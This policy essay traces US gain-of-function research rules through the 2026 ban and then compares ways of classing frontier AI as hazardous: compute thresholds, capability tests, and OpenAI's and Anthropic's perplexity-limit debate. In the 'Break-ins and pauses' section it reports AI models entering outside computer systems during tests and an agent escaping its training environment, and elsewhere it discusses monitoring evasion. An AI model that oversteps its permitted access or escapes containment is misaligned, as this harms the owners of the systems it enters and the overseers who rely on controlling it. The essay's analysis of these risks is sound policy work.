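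Fouchier replied in January 2015 that an average for all such laboratories was a poor measure of the risk at his own. None of the infections in the records involved a virus. His laboratory also had extra physical barriers, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs, and plans to isolate anyone who had been exposed. He lowered his risk estimate to account for these safeguards and concluded that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years.

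The two estimates differ by a factor of several million, far more than those of the two invented experts who disagreed about a reactor. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions about how much the safeguards help. Fouchier was right that a well-run influenza laboratory should be safer than average, but multiplying the effects of several safeguards is valid only if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times if their failures are unrelated. If the same tired worker is responsible for all three, the rate could be closer to one in 100.

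Better records would narrow the gap, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no single database collects reports of laboratory incidents and that some institutions do not report theirs to anyone outside. Some researchers therefore doubt that a risk-benefit assessment can settle the question. Others reply that people in many fields make such assessments with incomplete data. Neither of the two estimates covers deliberate misuse, which is even harder to quantify.

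In 2016 the advisory board concluded, without choosing between the estimates, that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House based its 2017 guidance on that conclusion.

### Three projects in five years

The 2017 framework replaced the named viruses with a general criterion. Officials at the US Department of Health and Human Services would review a proposal if the work could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The department was the only federal agency that set up such a process.

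By January 2023 the department had reviewed three projects. That month Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. A funding agency therefore had no standard for deciding which proposals to send for review, and the department could not be sure it was seeing all the risky ones. This makes it hard to tell whether there were only three reviews because such research is rare or because NIH's staff interpreted the criterion narrowly.

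A dispute about research in China shows how much the interpretation of research restrictions can matter. NIH had funded the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics later argued that the 2014 pause should have covered one of the experiments. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the modified one was not more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

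The COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin remains unresolved, gave this argument political weight. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a research accident, while the Democratic minority considered both a natural origin and an accident plausible.

The pandemic also exposed a weakness in the 2017 criterion, which required a pathogen to be highly virulent. COVID-19 killed a small share of those it infected but spread so widely that it killed millions. In October 2022, a draft from the advisory board proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high death rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board had also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

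### A policy that lasted until the day before it began

The White House adopted much of this advice in May 2024. Its new policy merged the rules on misuse with those on pandemic pathogens and raised the number of listed agents and toxins from 15 to 91, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers. A pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent to count as a pandemic risk. The rules were still narrower than a proposal many scientists had opposed the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

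Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he and his co-authors considered existing restrictions insufficient and expected the new policy to provide strong oversight.

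Universities had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), he also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a strategy on research that receives no federal money.

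NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later. In June it told everyone it funded to find projects that met the definition and report them by the end of the month, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Scientists had to apply a definition that several experts considered vague and too broad. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

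The agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. They also stopped some antibody research. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it doesn't fit well with the fear of a sudden pandemic that had driven the debate since 2011.

The replacement policy was due by early September 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, universities were subject to a suspension but had no working review procedure.

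### The 2026 definition

The policy of the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful
- weakening useful immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist useful drugs or other protection, or helping it avoid detection
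- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Under the policy, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to areas such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples in the policy include a surge in hospital admissions that stops a health system from working properly, and trade losses in an important farm product.

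The first outcome includes making mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so the government has classed a technology as hazardous before it exists. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

The government dropped the list of agents. A biological agent now means almost any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage materials. But the policy's seven outcomes closely resemble the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, so the drafters are only half right to describe the change as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

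The policy covers so many agents that it must rely mainly on the phrase about consequences for society to separate hazardous research from the rest. It sets no numerical threshold for those consequences. A related definition excludes outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, and includes those with a "non-trivial likelihood". Scientists therefore face the same problem of judgment as governments do under the International Law Commission's articles.

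The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) sees this as an improvement. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the result as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. Lipsitch disagrees, even though he has spent more than a decade asking for tighter rules. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

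### One tuberculosis project under the policy

Suppose a university team wants NIH money to study how tuberculosis might become resistant to a new drug, so that doctors can recognize resistance early. The project could lead to the third outcome on the list.

Before applying for NIH funding, the lead scientist must decide whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirm the decision in writing. If it might be, she and a university review committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies the application. If NIH is interested in funding the project, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.

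NIH then sends these documents to a new independent review body, which has experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and serves the whole federal government. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days. In a declared emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, officials can ask the body to finish its review within 30 days.

The central question would be whether a resistant strain could cause significant harm to society. The scientist could argue that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that other drugs would still work. A reviewer might answer that drug-resistant tuberculosis is already a serious problem for health services. Under a footnote, they must weigh any contribution to new treatments against the possible harm, but the footnote contains no guidance on how much that contribution should count.

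If the body finds a substantial risk that the project would produce such a strain, NIH cannot fund it as it stands. If the scientist changes the experiments enough to avoid that risk, NIH can fund them, and the university committee checks the work at least once a year. If the bacteria turn out to be more dangerous than she expected, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The text is unclear about what the plan is for. One passage allows "potential" gain-of-function research after a review, but another defines the plan as one that is not meant to allow dangerous or potential gain-of-function research at all. The second passage could lead a cautious university to abandon the project before applying.

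### Penalties, foreign research and AI

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so a false statement could expose a university to damages well above the grant itself. Each year, the review body may check up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the policy does not cover their work.

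These penalties are far heavier than those of 1976, when NIH could only withdraw its money. They also encourage scientists to err on the side of caution, because a scientist who wrongly calls a risky project safe may lose her funding for years, while one who drops a safe project faces no penalty under the policy.

The rules for foreign research depend mostly on where it takes place. The government will not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by certain institutions and individuals elsewhere abroad. A study of rice genes in a country of concern would lose its funding even if it involved no pathogen. In other countries, research that could threaten public health or security can receive funding only if the agency finds that the institution can oversee it adequately.

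The policy treats computer work more leniently than laboratory work. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological models and software, or to design new biological agents on a computer, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once they propose to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances that combine biology and AI.

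Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this exemption with the administration's AI plan of July 2025, which warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. The drafters may have wanted to protect useful work, such as vaccine design. The exemption makes more sense for accidents than for misuse. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but someone else could take it to a laboratory that ignores US rules.

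### What has happened since July

The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its deadlines for agencies to issue guidance are inconsistent. One passage gives them 120 days, which ended on 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, which ends on 16 January 2027. Universities have until January to set up their review committees. The independent review body was due by 18 October.

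NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the paused projects on hold until NIH issues its own requirements. The general suspension ends only when agencies publish their guidance and the review procedures are in place. A tuberculosis researcher whose project stopped in mid-2025 could therefore wait well over a year to learn how to apply for a review.

NIH has also started to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, 50 years after it issued them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that covers all biological hazards, modified or not, and removes some requirements for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October. If NIH adopts the policy, coverage under its biosafety rules will no longer depend on whether research uses recombinant DNA, the technique that first led the agency to regulate biologists.

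In October NIH also revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned its members from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting a wild virus does not enhance it, so the ban goes beyond gain-of-function research.

### What funding rules miss

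Consultants at Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A company that pays for its own experiments can still do research that the government will no longer fund. Tonix, for example, used its own money for the horsepox synthesis. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research.

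The policy covers some privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must examine all its research in the field and report privately funded gain-of-function work to its main federal funder every year. Companies without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Those that don't could become ineligible for future grants and contracts, but that gives companies that never intend to apply little reason to comply.

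One US law already covers private laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone who holds certain dangerous agents or toxins to register and follow safety and security rules. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the 2023 totals as 226 registered organizations and 8,599 people. But the program relies on a list of agents, so a company that starts with an unlisted virus may escape it.

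Congress has considered a bill, the Risky Research Review Act, that would create a board within the executive branch to review federal funding for high-risk research. It too would leave privately funded research uncovered. A funding policy is also easier to change than a law. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that rules need to be flexible because policy rarely moves as fast as science. But flexibility has a drawback, as universities found after 2024, when they spent a year preparing for rules that the next president abruptly cancelled.

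US funding rules apply in other countries only to laboratories that want American money. NIH could influence Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam because it paid for some of the research there. NIH has no such influence over a foreign laboratory funded by its own government, and ending funding for countries of concern removes what little influence it had there.

### Little international law

WHO published a framework for responsible life sciences research in 2022. It advises governments, funders, universities and journals on how to assess and reduce the risks of accidents and misuse. Countries do not have to adopt it, and they can adapt it to their circumstances. Unlike research on live smallpox virus, individual experiments covered by the framework do not need WHO's approval.

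In 2024 the World Health Assembly urged countries to strengthen their controls on laboratory risks, including the risks of research with potentially serious consequences. Its resolution is a recommendation, and the United States, which has tried hardest to define this kind of research, has since left WHO.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding, but it forbids states to develop or keep biological agents only when those agents have no peaceful justification. A scientist who enhances a virus to design a vaccine has such a justification, however dangerous the virus. The convention also has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss how to strengthen it, including ways to check compliance.

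Stanford FSI's *Strengthen Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* announced an article in which Megan Palmer, David Relman and others called for a reset of US and global policy. Agreement would be harder to reach than it was for smallpox, because many countries study influenza and coronaviruses, and each would have to trust the others to stop the same experiments.

### The virologists' case

Virologists argue that dangerous viruses keep changing whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know which changes would let a bird flu virus spread among people, they can look for those changes in wild strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Some also hope to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses. ASM, the main US society of microbiologists, said the 2026 policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that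 the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of banning research.

Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not prevent misuse of published results. Critics also doubt that the benefits require the riskiest experiments. Lipsitch and others have argued for safer ways to prepare for pandemics, such as vaccines that protect against many strains and faster vaccine production. They consider an experiment that could start a pandemic ethical only if no safer one would bring the same benefit to public health. The 2017 framework included a version of this test.

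Virologists have a stronger case when they object to the breadth of the new rules. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, 虎嗅网 reports. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also feared that the policy would restrict carefully regulated work. The paused tuberculosis projects are evidence for this objection. A definition that covers so much slow-moving, treatable disease will prevent some useful research, whether or not it reduces the risk of a pandemic.

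Defenders of the policy answer that most research can continue. ASPR says the policy does not obstruct basic research or essential medical products. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. But NIH's 1976 guidelines had already barred a few such experiments with recombinant DNA, and defined them narrowly enough that biologists could tell in advance whether their own experiments were prohibited.

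Some virologists also resent the idea that nobody regulates them. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, writes that virologists answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international authorities. That is true of most university laboratories in the United States but less true of private ones, because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the country has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties.

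## 2023 to 2026: how AI has been classed so far

US officials dropped their list of dangerous biological agents in 2026, and reviewers now judge what an experiment might do to society. Lawmakers who wanted to single out risky AI started with the amount of computing in a training run, which is much easier to measure than effects on society. AI companies have mostly preferred to test what a finished model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic objected within two weeks.

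### Counting operations

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that set a reporting threshold for training AI models at 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). A company planning a larger training run had to tell the federal government, explain how it protected the model's weights and share its safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

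Druzin and colleagues thought the order fell far short anyway, because it dealt with matters like fraud, disinformation and jobs. That is a little harsh, since the order's definition of the most worrying models included those that could evade human control or help people make biological weapons.

Under article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company developing the model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

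The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Under Annex XIII, it must consider factors including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU, for example, counts as having a high impact on the market. Whether a model is classed by the threshold or by the Commission, the company must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

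California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later rounds of training in the count. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness, but he signed it, probably because it mostly requires disclosure.

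None of the three laws made a company get a permit before training.

### One model and a moving line

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments the model reads, then by six. For each fragment, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program calculates how to adjust that weight.

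Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion fragments:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model's training compute is 20% above the European threshold but only 12% of the Californian one. On 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would take about 35 days. The company can do this calculation before training starts, and a regulator who knows how many chips the company has can check whether the answer is plausible.

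Better algorithms then let other companies build an equally capable model with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table uses a similar pace, with the computing needed falling to a third of its previous level each year.

| When a company trains the model | Operations for the same ability | Presumed to have systemic risk in the EU? |
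|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| A year later | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Two years later | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The last model could do everything the first one could, including any harm, but its developer would not have to notify anyone unless the Commission designated it. The Commission can lower the threshold without a new law, but a lower threshold would also cover many models with unremarkable abilities, whose developers used computing less efficiently.

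AI abilities have also been growing faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The group links this partly to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, when a program rewards the model for solving problems. A threshold that lawmakers negotiate over several years can be out of date by the time it applies.

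### Testing for dangerous abilities

Some companies have written safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance and explain what the company will do if a model has them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that follows such a framework treats this ability as an intolerable risk unless the company has adequate safeguards.

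To test whether a model helps novices carry out an attack, researchers can ask them to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without. If 5 out of 50 succeed alone and 20 out of 50 succeed with the model, the model has quadrupled the success rate. Someone still has to decide how large an increase is too much and judge how well success in a simulation predicts success with real materials.

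Tests like this measure danger much more directly than a count of operations does. Their main drawback is that they come after training, when somebody could already steal the model. The tests can also become too easy. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some level. A model's failure on a test is good evidence of this, but a company whose model passes every test has lost its easiest way to show that the model is safe. The post suggests using unsolved problems instead, though a model's failure to prove a theorem would be weak evidence that it couldn't help someone make weapons.

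### OpenAI proposes a limit on prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from its ability to predict text.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, for which a perfect score is 0.

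By this measure, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Companies could agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor them well enough.

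A limit on loss would deal with the problem in the table above, because a company that reached the same loss with a third of the computing would still reach the limit. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who preferred perplexity to computing for this reason. Loss is also easier to forecast than dangerous abilities, so a company would usually know in advance that a training run would reach the limit.

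A low loss is not dangerous in itself, so somebody has to work out which dangers come with which loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If he is right, companies would be choosing the first limit largely by guesswork.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

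### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three faults with loss as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with a loss limit is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

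Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

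Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* quantifies the first objection. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time about 52% as fast as the best such models overall. A limit on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. It could slow progress by less than that, because companies would put all their effort into the improvements that remained legal. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

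New evidence also supports OpenAI's side. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) found that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Perplexity may therefore be a poor measure of overall ability but a useful warning that people are losing the ability to supervise a model. Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on that ability.

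Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes publishing how it divides its computing power, and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check its figures. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but they can give conflicting results, and neither company has explained which would take precedence.

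### Break-ins and pauses

In the summer of 2026, AI models did limited but real damage during tests. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. METR investigated agents' behavior in another hacking incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

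OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. If a model can reach outside systems during training, a law that applies only once a model is released comes too late.

OpenAI's pauses resemble the one that biologists observed in 1974, but biologists everywhere stopped the same experiments before anything had gone wrong, while OpenAI stopped only its own work, after an incident, and complained of "a real competitive cost".

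On 29 September the leaders of six US technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and that officials were considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

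On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said humans must always keep control of AI and announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". His office said the agreement would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Negotiators would still have to decide which models it applied to.

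### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which also wrote the Lugano Convention, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Its parties must make sure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to identify and reduce risks to these throughout an AI system's life, give people ways to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The duties apply directly to public authorities, but each government can choose other suitable measures for private companies.

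Under the treaty, governments should match their measures to the severity and probability of the harm, much as they should under the International Law Commission's articles. The treaty has no computing threshold or list of dangerous models. However, it exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An ordinary training run would be exempt, but a test in which a model broke into a company's records might not be, since it could violate people's privacy.

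The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but does not count towards the three because it is not a member. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. At that point, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for the treaty's entry into force, even for the EU.

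### Do states already have a duty?

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution and the right to life create a duty to regulate AI. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI deals directly with the risk of human extinction.

In their view, the precautionary principle now covers any threat to humanity's existence, as well as environmental harm. Because extinction would be irreversible, a government could not use disagreement about its probability as an excuse for inaction. The right to life requires a state to protect people from others as well as to refrain from killing them. The precautionary principle adds a reason to act on unproven threats, which the right to life alone might not provide.

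The argument from the right to life is the stronger of the two. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. It held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities, including private ones. A state owes this duty to its own population, so a lawyer would not need to show that an AI disaster would cross a border.

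However, experts had warned the Turkish authorities about methane at that tip two years before it exploded. The hazard was specific and well understood. Warnings about AI are much less specific, so the argument has to rely on precaution, where the law is least settled. The WTO panel in the dispute over genetically modified crops declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle.

The break-ins of 2026 make it harder for governments to plead ignorance, because a properly informed observer now knows that models sometimes leave their test environments and enter other people's systems. That knowledge could support a duty to regulate how companies contain their models. It is much weaker support for a duty to prevent extinction, because no incident so far has come close to causing it.

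### The case against classing AI as hazardous

Opponents of classing AI as hazardous argue first that the evidence is weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too speculative to guide policy. They expected AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and preferred to strengthen defences against misuse. The speed of progress since then counts against some of their expectations, but models can improve quickly and still remain under human control.

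They also worried that strict rules would leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, because a large developer can afford audits and lawyers more easily than a university or a start-up can. If only a few firms train advanced models, a flaw in one model could affect many people.

Another objection is that caution also harms people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid regulation as well, since regulation also creates risks. Frontier models are general-purpose tools, so a limit meant to stop one dangerous use delays all the others, including medical uses that people may die waiting for. If companies had agreed in 2025 to stop at a loss of 0.80, they would have held back the OpenAI model that produced the new mathematics at a loss of 0.76.

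This objection is strongest against a ban or a long pause, and weaker against the laws governments have passed, which mostly make companies test, report and explain. Under the AI Act, a company that thinks the Commission has wrongly presumed its model to be risky can present evidence and ask for an exception. Wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe is harder to correct, particularly if the company has already published the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

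## The precedents applied to a frontier AI training run

A private company in state A trains a general-purpose AI model for 120 days, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It keeps the weights in one data centre and lets people in 100 countries use the model over the internet. Later it sends a copy of the weights to a company in state B.

As written, the rules on modified organisms, ocean fertilization and dangerous pathogens do not cover this run. But governments could adapt each set of rules to AI, keeping its trigger, duty and timetable. Some of the adapted rules would stop the run before it started, and others would apply only after the model had caused damage.

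### Consent before import

Under an AI version of the Cartagena Protocol, training would count as contained use because the weights stay behind the data centre's security and do not cross a border, much as modified plants stay in a sealed greenhouse. The country where the training takes place could regulate it under its own law, but no other country would have to consent.

Opening the model to users abroad would probably fall outside the Protocol too, because they receive only its answers. Those answers are like the oil pressed from a modified soybean, which the Protocol doesn't cover even though it covers the soybean. Excluding the oil makes sense because oil cannot reproduce, but an AI model's answers can include malicious code, so people in 100 countries could face many of the model's dangers before their governments had a say. The Protocol's procedure for grain might suit this stage better.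 Under it, State A would post its approval of the model on a public website within 15 days, and other governments would decide under their own laws whether to allow it.

Sending the weights to state B is the first step that would clearly need foreign consent. Even then, the recipient could argue that keeping them in a secure data centre is also contained use. If that argument failed, state B's authority would normally have 270 days to decide. The notification has to describe the model's new characteristics, which the company can test for properly only after training, so the 270 days would start around day 120 at the earliest and could run until day 390. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a rival could by then train an equally capable model with less than half the operations.

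A wait of that length may be worthwhile if state B has few specialists and needs time to find some. But a consent rule works only if state B can keep the model out while it decides. If the company published the weights online, they would reach every country at once and there would be no shipment to stop. If thieves copied the weights, the closest rule would be the Protocol's article on unintentional movements, under which state A would have to warn countries likely to suffer significant harm.

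### Liability after damage

An AI version of the Lugano Convention could cover the run from its first day, because the Convention applies to growing and storing a dangerous organism as well as releasing it. The company might need insurance but would not need a permit. A court would decide whether the run was a dangerous activity only after somebody claimed compensation for damage.

Suppose an intruder uses the model to break into a hospital's network in a third country, and the hospital spends $30 million on repairs. The court would consider whether the model, its training and the conditions of its use together posed a significant risk. If the company's safety measures were appropriate, it could rely on the defence for damage that a third party causes deliberately. If the model had broken in by itself during a test, as several did in 2026, there would be no third party to blame. Once state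 B had a copy, the hospital would also have to show which copy the intruder had used.

Tran looks to nuclear law for ways around such disputes. The nuclear treaties channel every claim to the reactor's operator, so a victim need not work out which supplier was at fault. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, compensation comes in three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from an arrangement between states. An AI accident that cost €20 billion would exhaust those minimums and leave more than 90% of the loss unpaid.

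Channelling is harder when several companies contribute to one AI product. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and gives patients wrong information. The local firm is easier to hold responsible but may be too small to pay, and the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is responsible. In state A's case, one company trains the model and controls access to it, so governments could channel claims to that company at least until it sends the weights abroad.

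They would still have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and Tran points out that poorer countries might be unable to afford compulsory cover. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should financially back AI companies, since the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits. International bodies ran no-fault schemes for COVID-19 vaccine injuries because mass vaccination was urgent and benefited the public, but it is less clear that AI products benefit the public.

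Liability would still be useful to the hospital, because an insurer can estimate a loss of that size and a large company can pay it. It works poorly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction. Tran expects competition between the United States and China to make agreement on liability difficult, and the Lugano Convention failed even without that obstacle.

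### A permitted list of training runs

The London parties could treat most ocean fertilization as dumping, which their treaty already banned. Governments cannot do the same with AI, because no treaty bans training a model.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the nearest candidate. Its parties could agree that very large training runs are tests risky enough to fall outside its exemption for research. That would stretch the text further than the London parties stretched theirs, and would impose only a general duty to manage the risks. Druzin and colleagues cite the convention's article on moratoria and bans, but that article concerns uses of AI and lets each party judge for itself. A government could therefore comply without examining training at all.

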